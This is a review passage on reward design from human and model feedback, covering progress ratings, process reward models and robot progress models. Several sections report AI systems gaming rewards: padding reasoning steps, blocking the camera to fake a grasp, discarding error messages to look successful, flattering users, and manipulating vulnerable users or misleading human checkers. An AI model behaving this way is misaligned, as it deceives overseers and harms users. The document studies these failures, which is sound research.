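Because the task had only 30 cells, the learner could recalculate every cell's value about 40 times per step. In a large task, a learner has to concentrate on states near its current one. Knox and Stone tested this restriction with a planner that considered only routes of up to 40 steps from the robot's position. In the continuing task, with γ = 0.99, the robot's average time to its first success rose from 93 steps to 272.

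Knox and Stone again blame generous feedback. The learner starts with a value of 0 for every cell, and praise raises the values of cells the robot has already visited. Unexplored cells stay at 0, so the robot keeps returning to the cells it knows. The trainer then can't praise the steps near the goal because the robot never takes them. Higher starting values would encourage exploration, but the robot would appear to ignore its trainer for a while. With this planner, letting the task continue did not clearly improve overall success.

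Another experiment added a pit closer to the start than the water. As before, the learner that updated every cell did much better when the task continued, but it did worse than the learner that updated only nearby cells when the task ended at the water or the pit (p = 0.037 for reaching the water ten times). Knox and Stone suspect that the second learner, the weaker planner, was less able to find the loops in its trainer's feedback. If so, an engineer who tests human feedback on a weak learner may see no problem until a stronger one replaces it. For current applications, Knox and Stone recommend myopic learning, because large tasks make it hard to avoid concentrating on nearby states.

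### Praise as a message

Trainers may create loops because they don't think of praise as something a learner might try to collect. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) compares two hypotheses about why an owner gives a dog a biscuit. Under the reinforcement hypothesis, the owner expects the dog to repeat the behaviour to get more biscuits. Under the communication hypothesis, the owner is telling the dog that it did the right thing.

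The reinforcement hypothesis suits an ordinary reward-maximising learner. A learner that treats feedback as communication instead tries to infer the policy π* that the teacher has in mind:

P(π* | h) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π*) × …

Here h is the history so far, and fᵢ is the teacher's feedback on action aᵢ in state sᵢ. Suppose the learner assumes that teachers praise correct steps 90% of the time and incorrect ones 10% of the time. If it starts undecided about a step, one piece of praise makes it 90% confident that the step is correct, and a second makes it 99% confident. It gains nothing by going back for the same praise.

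Ho and colleagues tested how people teach, using a virtual dog on a 3 × 3 grid. The dog had to walk up the left side and along the top to a house in the far corner, without entering the four garden tiles. Thirty-nine people watched 24 different dogs take one step each and gave feedback on a scale from −1 (a mild electric shock) to +1 (a few treats).

A dog can exploit this feedback by walking most of the way to the house, then cutting back through the garden to the start. The average feedback for this six-step loop totalled +1.20. The participants also judged which mixtures of praise and punishment a dog would prefer to nothing, and by their own judgements 36 of the 39 had created at least one loop worth repeating. The result did not depend on the type of reward. In a follow-up with 80 people, 36 of the 40 who gave physical rewards and punishments created such loops, as did 35 of the 40 who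 gave only praise and scolding.

Most people followed one of two patterns. Fifteen praised correct steps and punished incorrect ones, as the communication hypothesis predicts. Another 16 praised any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house. This is similar to rewarding the level of a progress rating, because the dog gets praise for being in a good position.

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, also had 37 people train a single dog whose improvement was scripted over eight simulated days. After two perfect days, the dog walked the six-step loop, and 24 of the 37 people gave it positive feedback overall, with an average of +0.67. When Ho and colleagues extended the perfect period to seven days with a new group, the average fell to +0.19, not significantly different from 0. People reduced their praise as the dog improved, which fits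 the evidence that feedback depends on the learner's policy, but they still praised the steps along the way.

In the strongest test, Ho and colleagues had 180 people train virtual dogs, each controlled by one of six learning algorithms. Four algorithms maximised reward and two inferred the teacher's intention. The dogs learned to stay on the path about equally well under all six. But only those that inferred the intention went into the house consistently, while the reward-maximisers stayed on the path and collected praise. Teachers did not give less praise to the learners that exploited it, and they gave slightly more to the ones that planned ahead. Simulated teachers succeeded with all six algorithms by rewarding only arrival at the house and punishing backward steps and entering the garden, so the task was teachable.

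On this account, the learner makes the mistake, because it treats a message as a reward to maximise. The experiments are convincing evidence that people create loops and leave them in place, but weaker evidence of what people intend. Randløv and Alstrøm also created a loop, even though they wrote their bicycle reward for a learner that would maximise it. Ten short training days also give a teacher little time to work out why a dog keeps turning back. Even as a message, praise for every step onto the path was misleading about which direction to go, although Ho and colleagues suggest that people may have been teaching "stay on the path" first.

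Adding up such feedback is risky regardless of intent. Progress ratings have an advantage because they show the size of a loss. The dog's teachers had to choose punishments large enough to cancel their earlier praise, but someone who rates progress at 50 and then at 25 has already reported how much the learner lost. A reward based on the signed change can use that number directly. These experiments didn't test whether raters would report such losses accurately while a learner was trying to exploit their ratings.

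### Language models that pad their reasoning

The same problem occurs when engineers train a language model on a score for each step of its reasoning. The scores come from a process reward model, a second model trained to judge whether each step is correct. A step can be correct and still contribute nothing to the answer.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on maths problems in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. A correct final answer earned 5 points, and each step earned its own score of up to 1. Six needless steps that scored 0.9 each would therefore earn more than the right answer. The model learned to write many short, empty steps, and eventually some that contained only a word or an emoji. When it was rewarded only for correct answers, its accuracy on a standard maths test rose from 24.9% to 30.6%. With the step scores added,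 accuracy fell from 24.9% to 11.2% after one pass through the training data.

Penalising length did not reliably solve the problem. Gao and colleagues constructed padded solutions and found that, with a fixed penalty per step, some still scored higher than the original solution. Dividing by length also failed for some kinds of repetition. They proposed two other ways to add up the scores, where rₖ is the score of step k:

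- **Clip** replaces each score with min(rₖ − η, 0), where η is a threshold. Good steps earn 0 and poor ones lose points, so padding can't earn anything.
- **Delta** pays rₖ − rₖ₊₁, the step's score minus the next one. It drops the score of the last step, which the reward for a correct answer already covers.

With Delta, the intermediate scores cancel much as they do in potential-based shaping. From any step before the last, the remaining rewards add up to that step's own score plus the reward for a correct answer. The learner therefore gains nothing at that step from raising later scores, but it still gains from reaching a correct answer.

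Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) proposed a third rule in *Stop Summation*, which takes the lowest score instead of the sum. Every step up to and including the worst one receives the worst step's score as its return, and later steps receive 0. The table compares the totals that three solutions earn from their step scores, with η = 0.8 for Clip and no reward for the final answer.

| Rule | Five steps at 0.9 | The same with 100 needless steps at 0.9 | Five steps, the third at 0.2 and the rest at 0.9 |
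|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.5 | 94.5 | 3.8 |
| Clip | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The Delta total is the same for all three solutions, but the learner can still detect the bad step because the return from that step onwards is only 0.2. Clip can make stopping early attractive, a weakness Knox and Stone also saw in all-negative feedback. The reward for a correct answer has to outweigh the incentive to stop.

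Gao and colleagues' two rules, Clip and Delta, each prevented the collapse. Accuracy was 30.3% with Clip, 30.7% with Delta and 31.4% with both, compared with 30.6% for training on correct answers alone. In this test, the rules made the step scores harmless, but the scores added at most 0.8 percentage points.

Cheng and colleagues found a larger benefit. They trained their process reward model on human judgements of whether each step was correct, then used it to train a 7-billion-parameter language model. When they summed the step scores, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy on five maths tests had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. When they used the minimum score instead, accuracy reached 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% from training on checked answers alone. Also checking the answers to a tenth of the problems raised it to 53.3%. These figures come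 from the best version saved during each run, so they leave out any later decline.

Summing the step scores taught the model to plan without solving anything, because planning steps scored well while attempts at a solution risked low scores. Using the minimum step score instead avoids this by making every step that leads up to a mistake less likely, with the largest reduction at the first incorrect step.

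But the minimum eventually failed too. At about step 270, the model trained without checked answers began to produce irrelevant replies such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that relied only on step scores. They explain that the process reward model scores each step without access to later ones, so it gave these replies high scores even though no solution followed. Taking the minimum also favours short replies, because adding a step can lower the minimum but never raise it.

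Rewards for brevity can create a related problem. *Beyond Token Length* (2025) penalises correct answers that use more steps than necessary. The model first shortened its reasoning as intended, then began merging several steps into one paragraph to reduce the count. The researchers solved this by ending training once the answers stopped getting shorter. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists Clip and Delta as remedies for padding, along with step-level length penalties based on a trained estimate of the reward model's bias.

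A language model controls where each step ends, so it can change the number of scores it receives. A robot whose raters pause the recording at fixed intervals can't merge or split its steps, so it can get more scores only by taking longer.

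## Raters who are mistaken or can be influenced

The rater who gave 90 to a cup of cold tea would have made that mistake under any rule for turning ratings into reward, because such a rule can't make a rating accurate. Some raters can't see the facts they need, and others see everything but misunderstand how the world works. Sometimes the learner can also change what the rater says.

### A hand in front of the camera

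In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots on people's choices between pairs of short video clips. Amodei and colleagues reported that when the task was to grasp an object with a robot hand, the learner ended up placing the hand between the camera and the object. The people judging the clips saw the scene from one angle, so this looked like a grasp to them.

Someone rating progress from the same video would probably have given a high number too. Averaging ratings from more people wouldn't help, because it removes only the errors that differ between raters, and all of them see the same misleading video.

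Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out the general theory. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual name for training on a reward learned from people's comparisons. The person sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and judges the return to expect given that belief:

G_obs(run) = Σ B(run′ | what the person saw) × G(run′)

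Here G is the true return, B is the probability the person assigns to each run that could have produced what they saw, and the sum covers all such runs. Standard RLHF assumes that the person saw everything, so if a given state always produces the same observation, it learns G_obs up to a constant and trains the policy that looks best to the person.

A run's overestimation error is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, and its underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short. Lang and colleagues define two failures, both relative to the policy that is truly best:

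- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy looks better than the best one and has a larger average overestimation error.
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a smaller average underestimation error but a lower true return. It pays too much to make its good work visible.

They prove that if no policy is both best-looking and truly best, then the best-looking policy shows at least one of these failures. A policy's apparent return is its true return plus the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. The best-looking policy has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than the truly best policy, so it must have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. The definition of deceptive inflation doesn't require any intention to deceive.

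### Hiding an error message

In one of their examples, a software assistant installs a graphics driver and then CUDA, a package that needs the driver. The person judging it sees only a log. Installing the driver adds 1 to the reward, installing CUDA adds 10, and failing to install CUDA subtracts 5. The assistant can also discard error messages, which removes failures from the log but leaves successes. The person dislikes this, so hiding a failure subtracts 1 more.

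Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. When CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the person thinks it equally likely that the assistant hid a failure, for a return of 1 − 6 = −5, or never tried, for a return of 1, so they estimate an expected return of −2. When the log shows a failure, they correctly estimate the return as 1 − 5 = −4.

| Plan | True average return | Apparent average return |
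|---|---|---|
| Install CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and discard errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stop after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 |

Training on this person's judgements produces an assistant that discards errors. Logging them would look better to the person only if the person were more than 5/6 sure that a log showing no errors meant a hidden failure.

A more suspicious rater can cause overjustification instead. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, and the person is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. The best plan is to stop after the driver, for a return of 1, but the person estimates its return at −4.4. Trying openly has a return of −2.5, which the person estimates correctly. The trained assistant therefore attempts an installation that will probably fail, because that is the only way to show it isn't hiding a failed attempt. When the chance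 of success is above zero but below one in three, no level of suspicion makes the best plan look best to the rater.

A tea-making arm could fail in the same way. If its raters doubt that there is water in the cup, tilting the cup towards the camera after every pour would raise its ratings, but it would also take time and might spill some tea.

One fix is to include the rater's limited view in the calculation. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated raters whose beliefs they knew exactly, and it produced the best policy in three of four test cases. It failed in the fourth, shown in the table, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant would have discarded errors, so one can't tell from the choices how much the rater values each kind of success. When the choices do determine the return, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors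 in it. But an engineer would still have to find out what real raters assume about what they can't see, and those assumptions probably vary.

### Beliefs about slippery ground

A rater who can see clearly may still misjudge progress if they have the wrong idea of what will happen next. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) tested whether such beliefs change people's feedback when their goal stays the same.

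Their 211 participants, mostly undergraduates, helped plan routes for a cartoon elf that had to reach a cookie on a 6 × 12 grid without falling into holes. The researchers told a random half of the participants that the ground was stable and the edges of the holes were completely safe. They told the others that the tiles were extremely slippery and sloped towards the holes. The elf never walked any of the routes, so participants couldn't find out by watching whether what they had been told was true.

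Participants then rated how likely the elf was to slip on a route beside the holes. They also gave feedback in three ways: they chose between two routes, dragged a route into a new shape, and placed obstacles that forced the elf to replan. Shaheen and colleagues scored the feedback by how closely it matched the best routes for slippery ground rather than stable ground.

They analysed participants who saw pictures of grass separately from those who saw ice. All figures are in standard deviations.

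| Difference between the two instructions | Grass | Ice |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk of slipping | 1.33 | 0.92 |
| Feedback, through perceived risk | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Feedback, by other routes | 0.48 | 0.66 |

The last two rows add up to a shift of about one standard deviation in each group. This is a large effect, and the random assignment is good evidence that the instructions caused it. The split between the two rows is less certain, because the researchers randomised the instructions and not the beliefs. Some people told to "BE CAREFUL!" may simply have obeyed, but a single five-point question is a crude measure of belief and may have missed part of the influence of belief.

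The effect did not differ detectably between the three kinds of feedback, so replacing comparisons with corrections would probably not remove it. Shaheen and colleagues did not test progress ratings or train a learner.

The likely harm to a learner can be worked out from their maps, where each step subtracts 1 from the reward, a fall subtracts 100, and a slippery tile beside a hole sends the elf into it one time in three. Ignoring discounting, avoiding one such tile justifies a detour of about 33 steps, but on stable ground the same detour only wastes steps. A program that assumes the rater knows the ground is stable has to attribute the detour to something else, such as a preference for long routes, and the learner may then take long routes everywhere.

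Progress ratings may suffer less from raters' mistakes, since raters judge how much of the task is done and not which route is wise. But they still have to decide what counts as done. Someone who wrongly believes that a kettle needs to boil twice will keep the rating at 40 even while the arm pours water that is ready. Raters' beliefs about the learner could matter too. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar et al., 2025) proposes that people's preferences depend partly on what they think the agent can do, so a rater who considers the arm clumsy might mark down a move that it can make safely.

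Letting raters watch the results should correct some of these beliefs, but not all of them. Shaheen and colleagues point out that a cautious rater may never let the agent try a shortcut and so never find out that it is safe.

### Choosing whom to ask

So far, the rater's error has stayed constant and the learner has only adapted to it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that is still learning its reward function while it acts, and whose actions can affect what it learns.

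Their example is a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. The child will receive a reward of 10 if the goal is banking but only 1 if it is medicine, because banking is easier. If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child learns nothing by asking and chooses the goal by choosing which parent to ask. A tea-making arm would be in the same position if it could choose whether a lenient or a strict rater inspected the finished cup.

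Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable. To define this, let h be a complete history of what the learner did and saw, and let e(h) be the average reward function that the process assigns after that history. The process is **unriggable** if, from any point onwards, the sum

Σ P(h | policy) × e(h)

is the same for every policy. The learner's actions may decide how much it finds out, but they can't push the expected answer in either direction.

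A riggable process can make a learner accept a guaranteed loss of reward. Suppose asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1 whichever goal the child ends up with. Asking her is then worse by the standards of both a banker and a doctor, but the child still does it, because the reward is 10 − 1 = 9 after asking her and only 1 otherwise. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process can produce this behaviour if the rewards are relabelled suitably.

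Armstrong and colleagues also trained learners on a small grid with the parents, some money and a stethoscope. When both parents would have said "doctor", the learner avoided them. Until it asked, it counted half of each reward, so going straight for the money scored 4.9 by that calculation but −0.1 by the correct reward. This learner had been given full information about how its reward would be set. An ordinary robot lacks that information, but it could still come across a behaviour that raises its ratings by accident, and training would then reinforce it.

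An unriggable process can still be manipulated in some ways. For example, suppose a chess program plays white or black on the toss of a coin and gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded if the opposite side wins instead. Each colour still has an even chance of being the rewarded one, so the process counts as unriggable. But the program now gets its reward by losing, which is much easier.

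A stronger condition rules this out. A process is **uninfluenceable** if the reward depends only on facts about the environment, which the learner can discover but not change. For instance, if the child's parents always agree, asking either of them reveals the answer without affecting it. A designer can make any process meet this condition by defining the reward as what the rater would have said if the learner had followed some fixed, harmless policy. The learner can still flatter the rater, but it learns nothing from doing so about what the rater would have said under that policy.

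The hard part is working out that hypothetical answer. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, and live progress ratings fit that description.

### Language models and their graders

Robots have few ways to work on a rater's opinion. Language models have many, since their output consists of words that the grader reads.

A model can learn to flatter without a clever strategy, because people reward flattery. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites an analysis by Sharma and colleagues, who found that human evaluators more often preferred responses that matched a user's beliefs, and that training against models of those preferences sometimes sacrificed truth for agreement. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model excessively flattering. *How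 RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces the problem to biased comparisons, which bias the reward and then the policy. Its proposed correction prevents training from increasing the model's agreement with users' opinions, while keeping the model as close as possible to what ordinary training would have produced.

Arguments can also change numerical ratings. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2026), Palta, Rankel and colleagues collected 3,000 human ratings of how plausible answers to commonsense questions were. Average ratings rose when people saw a model's argument for an answer and fell when they saw one against it. Nobody had trained the model to influence these raters. This is probably the most relevant result for software agents, because a person who judges an agent's progress often relies on the agent's own account of what it has done.

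Training can make models more persuasive. The Decoder reported on experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues in which additional training had a larger effect than model size. One method used a reward model to select the most convincing answers. Two differently trained versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 percentage points in persuasion, while ten times more computing power added 1.59 points. But the participants were not grading the models, and the researchers were trying to increase persuasion.

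The behaviour is more worrying when nobody intends it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), researchers trained a small language model on feedback from simulated users, in one case as a therapy chatbot. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the model learned to identify them from cues in the conversation and treat them harmfully, while behaving normally with everyone else. Spot checks are weak protection because, at that rate, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. A language model played the users, so the experiment shows that a model can learn this behaviour from feedback, but is weaker evidence of how often real users would trigger it.

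The best-known experiment with human judges is harder to interpret. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about stories and to write programs, then gave people three to ten minutes to check the results. The models did not get better at the tasks, but the rate at which people accepted wrong work rose by 24.1% for the questions and 18.3% for the programs.

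Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). In the story task, the software had cut the stories so short that the model being trained could not have answered 86–88% of the questions from the remaining text, and the reward model received none of the story. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full text and switched to a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had fallen slightly in the original experiment.

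They reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the study with human judges. Their changes also don't fully isolate the effect of the missing text. When they cut the stories again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. Still, the criticism seriously weakens the original result as evidence about normal training. One of the original researchers defended the limited information as a realistic feature of human evaluation. On that reading, the experiment is a case of partial observation, in which a grader who hasn't read the story can only reward an argument for sounding right.

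Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They add that the known cases in commercial systems came from user feedback, which differs from paid annotators' feedback. None of these experiments trained a learner on progress ratings.

### Inflated ratings under potential-based shaping

The policy-invariance theorem implies that potential-based shaping handles an inflated rating better than the other rules for turning ratings into reward. The argument below is based on the theorem, and none of the experiments above tested it.

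Suppose γ = 0.9 and an attempt at making tea stops after four steps. The arm gets halfway and then stalls, so accurate ratings after each step would be 25, 50, 50 and 50. At one of the last three ratings, the arm holds the cup so that it looks nearly full, and the rater gives 90 instead of 50. The table lists how much this raises the arm's return.

| Payment rule | Second rating inflated | Last rating inflated |
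|---|---|---|
| Level | 36 | 29.16 |
| Rises only | 36 | 29.16 |
| Signed change | 3.6 | 29.16 |
| Potential-based, final potential 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Final rating as the only reward | 0 | 29.16 |

If the engineer uses one rating per visit and sets the final potential to 0, potential-based shaping gives the agent no net reward for the extra 40 points in either position. This holds whether the rater was tired, had a poor view or was tricked.

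If the final rating is itself the reward, the arm keeps all 40 points, apart from discounting. A pass mark of 90, like the one that made the cold tea the best choice, can be worse, because influencing the rater to give 90 instead of 89 earns the full reward of 100. Shaping can't correct either reward. Lang and colleagues draw the same distinction in their own setting between shaping, which shifts every return by a constant, and a rater's limited view, which can leave real doubt about which policy the person wants.

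Even with an independent completion reward, the cancellation doesn't protect the learner while it is still learning. In the example, the inflated second rating raises the reward for that step from 20 to 56 and lowers the reward for the next step from −5 to −45. A myopic learner responds only to the 56 and learns to show off the cup. A far-sighted learner will eventually discover that the gain doesn't last, but may show off the cup in many attempts first.

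The first rating of an attempt does not cancel out of the return, and a lower first rating makes the return higher. The rater normally gives it before the arm has moved, so the learner cannot exploit it within a single attempt. But a learner that added up its reward across attempts would gain by leaving the kitchen in a state that made the next cup of tea look further from finished.

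## Training a model to give the ratings

People can't rate every step of a long training run. In one set of simulated robot tasks that Nie and colleagues used, a run lasted up to 1.2 million steps, and the learner needed a new rating about every five steps. At five seconds per rating, a person would need more than 330 hours to rate one of the longest runs. Engineers therefore usually train a progress model on a limited set of examples and let it rate everything else. The learner then adapts to the model's errors, which can include ones that no person would make.

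### What the model sees and what it outputs

The simplest progress model sees only the current camera image. This is fast, but a single image can mislead a model, just as it can a human rater. Adding a few recent frames helps. A full recording gives the most evidence, including what happened next, but is available only after the attempt ends. In their July 2026 survey, Zhang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between better evidence and being able to use the model during the task. The model also needs to know the goal, usually from a sentence and sometimes from a picture of the finished result. A sentence is easier to provide but may leave out details such as how full a cup should be.

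Most models output a level, a number for the current state, like a person's progress rating. Others output a change, a signed number for the progress made or lost from one frame to another, or rank states or whole runs.

If a model predicts the level of progress in each state, an engineer can use that level as a potential, so a robot arm gains nothing by leaving a state and returning to it. Predicting the change from each action separately doesn't guarantee this. If the model predicts +12 for lifting a cup and −10 for putting it back, the arm can gain about 2 points each time it does both. Rankings are easier to collect than numerical ratings, but they don't show how large each difference is, so the engineer still has to fit a score to them.

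### Elapsed time as a label

The most direct labels come from people, who can give numbers, draw progress curves (reward sketching) or mark the frame where the task succeeds. A cheaper method is to have people mark only the boundaries between stages and let software fill in the numbers between them. Fully automatic labels can come from a simulator, from another AI model or, most commonly, from the clock. In a successful demonstration that starts at time t₀ and finishes at t_S, the label at time t is

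y = (t − t₀) / (t_S − t₀)

Labeling each frame by its position in the video, so that a frame halfway through gets 0.5, takes almost no work. Nie and colleagues could therefore start their model's training with about 20,000 hours of robot and human video. The labels are reasonable if the demonstrator works steadily, but Zhang and colleagues point out that real progress is uneven. Careful alignment can take a long time with little visible change, and then one movement completes a whole stage.

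Elapsed time is a much worse measure of progress once the learner starts to fail. Suppose the tea-making arm drops the cup 12 seconds into a 20-second attempt and picks it up again at 16 seconds. Measured by elapsed time, its progress rises from 0.6 to 0.8 while the cup is on the table. Potential-based shaping with these numbers gives the arm a reward of about 0.2 for the time it spent recovering from its mistake. The arm loses this reward by the end of the attempt, but early in training the reward still favours the wrong actions.

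A model trained on smooth demonstrations can make the same error, because progress only goes up in its training data. Nie and colleagues tested one on 46 recordings in which the robot lost something it had achieved and never got it back. The model scored later frames below the moment before the loss in only 42% of comparisons.

Some engineers play demonstrations backwards to create examples of falling progress. In *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) object that reversed clips can be physically implausible. A lift played in reverse shows a gripper carefully lowering a cup, which doesn't look like a cup slipping from its grip. They had real mistakes marked instead, and made the target progress value fall during each one, no faster than it had been rising. If progress stands at 0.50 and has been rising by 0.01 per frame, a 20-frame mistake lowers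 it to 0.30.

This corrects the direction of change, but the size of the decrease still depends on how long the mistake lasts, so a slow fumble lowers the target more than a quick drop. Wang and colleagues also count an empty grasp as a mistake, so the target can fall when the robot has lost no progress. They measured how well their model matched these targets but did not use it to train a policy.

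### Marking events instead of amounts

Event2Reward, which Nie and colleagues published in October 2026, adds marked events to the elapsed-time labels from smooth runs. The marks cover four kinds of event:

- a stall, after which the robot carries on
- a setback that the robot later recovers from
- a point after which the robot gets no further
- a setback that it never recovers from

A missed grasp is not a setback under these rules, because it doesn't undo any progress. Failure alone doesn't count as a setback either, because a failed run can keep some of its progress.

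The final collection has 72,592 recordings of real robots, and almost two-thirds of them are failures. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went through each recording twice, first to find possible events and then to look closely at the frames around them. People annotated the same recordings without seeing its labels, and other reviewers settled the disagreements. The researchers published an audit covering 8,146 of the recordings, in which reviewers examined 1,370 disputed cases. They sided with the human annotator in 1,079 and with the model in 230, so the model's labels alone would have been noticeably worse. Agreement between the two was a fairly good sign of accuracy, since only 26 of the 800 agreed recordings that were checked needed correction.

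Event2Reward sees the instruction, the first image of the attempt, the five most recent images and, if available, a picture of the finished task. It outputs a level from 0 to 1. When the robot drops a cup and later recovers it, training penalises the model by

loss = max(0, p − min(p_before, p_after) + m)²

Here p is the score while the cup is down, p_before is the score just before the drop, p_after is the score after the recovery, and m is a margin, normally 0.1. Suppose the model gives 0.60 before the drop and 0.55 after the recovery. Any score up to 0.45 for the dropped cup has no penalty. A score of 0.58 has a penalty of (0.58 − 0.55 + 0.1)², or about 0.017, and training lowers that score. The two reference scores stay fixed during this update, so the model can't reduce the penalty by raising its score for the moment before the drop.

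The other events have similar penalties. The score should stay within 0.02 of its earlier value after a stall, should not rise above that value if the run gets no further, and should be at least 0.1 below it after an unrecovered setback. The margin is only a training setting, and the actual numbers come from the model.

The engineer then freezes the model and uses its scores as potentials, alongside a reward of 1 for success. If γ = 0.998 and a drop lowers the score from 0.60 to 0.45, the arm loses 0.15. If a clock-trained model instead raised the score to 0.65 after the same drop, the arm would gain 0.05. In simulation, Nie and colleagues set the final potential to 0 at success and at the time limit, and counted no reward after that, so the shaping rewards cancel as the theorem requires.

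### Which labels helped

To find out which labels mattered, Nie and colleagues trained several versions of a reward model from the same starting point. They used each version to train policies on four long tasks from LIBERO, a standard set of simulated robot-arm tasks, with five runs per task.

| Labels for the progress model | Average success over training | Success at the last test |
|---|---|---|
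| No progress model, completion reward only | 14.9% | 27.1% |
| Elapsed time | 19.6% | 46.1% |
| Elapsed time and which runs succeeded | 19.4% | 46.9% |
| Event marks only | 8.3% | 17.9% |
| Elapsed time and event marks | 36.7% | 74.7% |

The first column averages success over all of training, so it is lower than the final result and rises with faster learning. A control version used the same mix of recordings without the event penalty and averaged 19.1%. The improvement therefore came from the marks, not from the choice of recordings.

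Training the model to recognize successful runs did not help, even though that version picked the successful run 95% of the time when given one success and one failure on the same task. The reward depends on changes from moment to moment, which can't be worked out from a judgement about a whole run.

The version that used only event marks failed for a different reason. It put setbacks in the right order more often than any other version, but all its scores lay between about 0.001 and 0.005. The shaping rewards were so small that the learner was in effect training only on the completion reward.

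Even the best version was far from reliable. When a loss was never recovered, it scored later frames below the moment before the loss in only 54% of comparisons, up from 42% with elapsed time alone. Zhang and colleagues warn that a reward can improve a policy without representing progress accurately, and this seems to be an example. The exact size of the improvement is uncertain because results varied a lot between runs and each version was a single trained model.

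### When shaping is worse than no shaping

The larger comparison covered 40 LIBERO tasks in four groups of ten. It included two other progress models: Robo-Dopamine, which Tan and colleagues built, and Robometer, which learns from elapsed time, success labels and comparisons between runs. All three models supplied potentials for the same shaping formula.

| Rewards | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
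|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion only | 36.80% | 47.40% | 66.36% | 26.84% |
| With Robo-Dopamine | 36.72% | 57.56% | 64.00% | 31.72% |
| With Robometer | 34.04% | 60.56% | 56.44% | 40.88% |
| With Event2Reward | 46.92% | 72.16% | 76.32% | 54.64% |

Event2Reward came first in every group and beat the completion reward by 18 percentage points on average. The comparison with Robo-Dopamine is not quite even, because that model adapted to each task from one demonstration, while the other two had 200 recordings per group.

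Training with the rival models sometimes worked worse than training with no progress model. On LIBERO-Goal, policies trained with Robometer succeeded 56.44% of the time, compared with 66.36% for the completion reward alone. That gap is large relative to the variation between runs. The other shortfalls, all under three percentage points, could be due to chance.

This is consistent with the policy-invariance theorem, because the theorem is about the best policy, while the table shows how good the policies were after 200,000 training steps for the first three groups and 1.2 million for LIBERO-10. Learning was not over by then. With Event2Reward, success on LIBERO-Object rose from 72% at 200,000 steps to 85% at 300,000.

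A bad potential slows learning because the arm gets the extra reward immediately and loses most of it much later. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.6 to an arm that has picked up the wrong bowl. The arm gains about 0.6 at once. With γ = 0.998, it loses only 0.0012 per step while it holds the bowl, and most of the deduction comes when it lets go or the attempt ends, up to 300 steps later. Until the learner connects that deduction with the grasp, it overestimates the value of picking up the wrong bowl. The theorem's guarantee therefore helps only if training runs long enough, and most robot projects can't train that long.

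A good progress model may not need a large collection of marked failures. Nie and colleagues also tested a version of Event2Reward that skipped the training stage on the large collection and learned from events only in the 200 LIBERO-Object recordings. It reached 70.1% on LIBERO-Object, compared with 72.2% for the full model, a difference that could be due to chance. With only 40 recordings, it reached 64.5%, above Robometer's result with 200.

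### Results on real robots

On real robots, a person judged whether each attempt had succeeded, and the learner received a reward of 1 if it had, so the goal didn't depend on the progress model. Nie and colleagues adapted Event2Reward to each task with five successful recordings and five flawed ones. Marking the events in the flawed recordings took about a minute per task.

| Rewards, after 30 minutes of training | Three insertion tasks | Three tasks with larger objects |
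|---|---|---|
| Completion only | 23.3% | 66.7% |
| With Robometer | 37.8% | 81.7% |
| With Event2Reward | 60.0% | 90.0% |

The insertion tasks were fitting a plug, a memory module and an Ethernet connector. The others were stacking bowls, pressing buttons in order, and moving a cabbage, an ear of corn and a pepper onto a plate.

 

Each figure for a group of three tasks comes from nine trained policies, each tested 20 times. Event2Reward did best on five of the six tasks and tied with Robometer on stacking bowls. In a separate test with one run per method, the robot took 15 minutes to first insert the plug ten times in a row with Event2Reward, and about 45 minutes with the completion reward alone.

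### General models as raters

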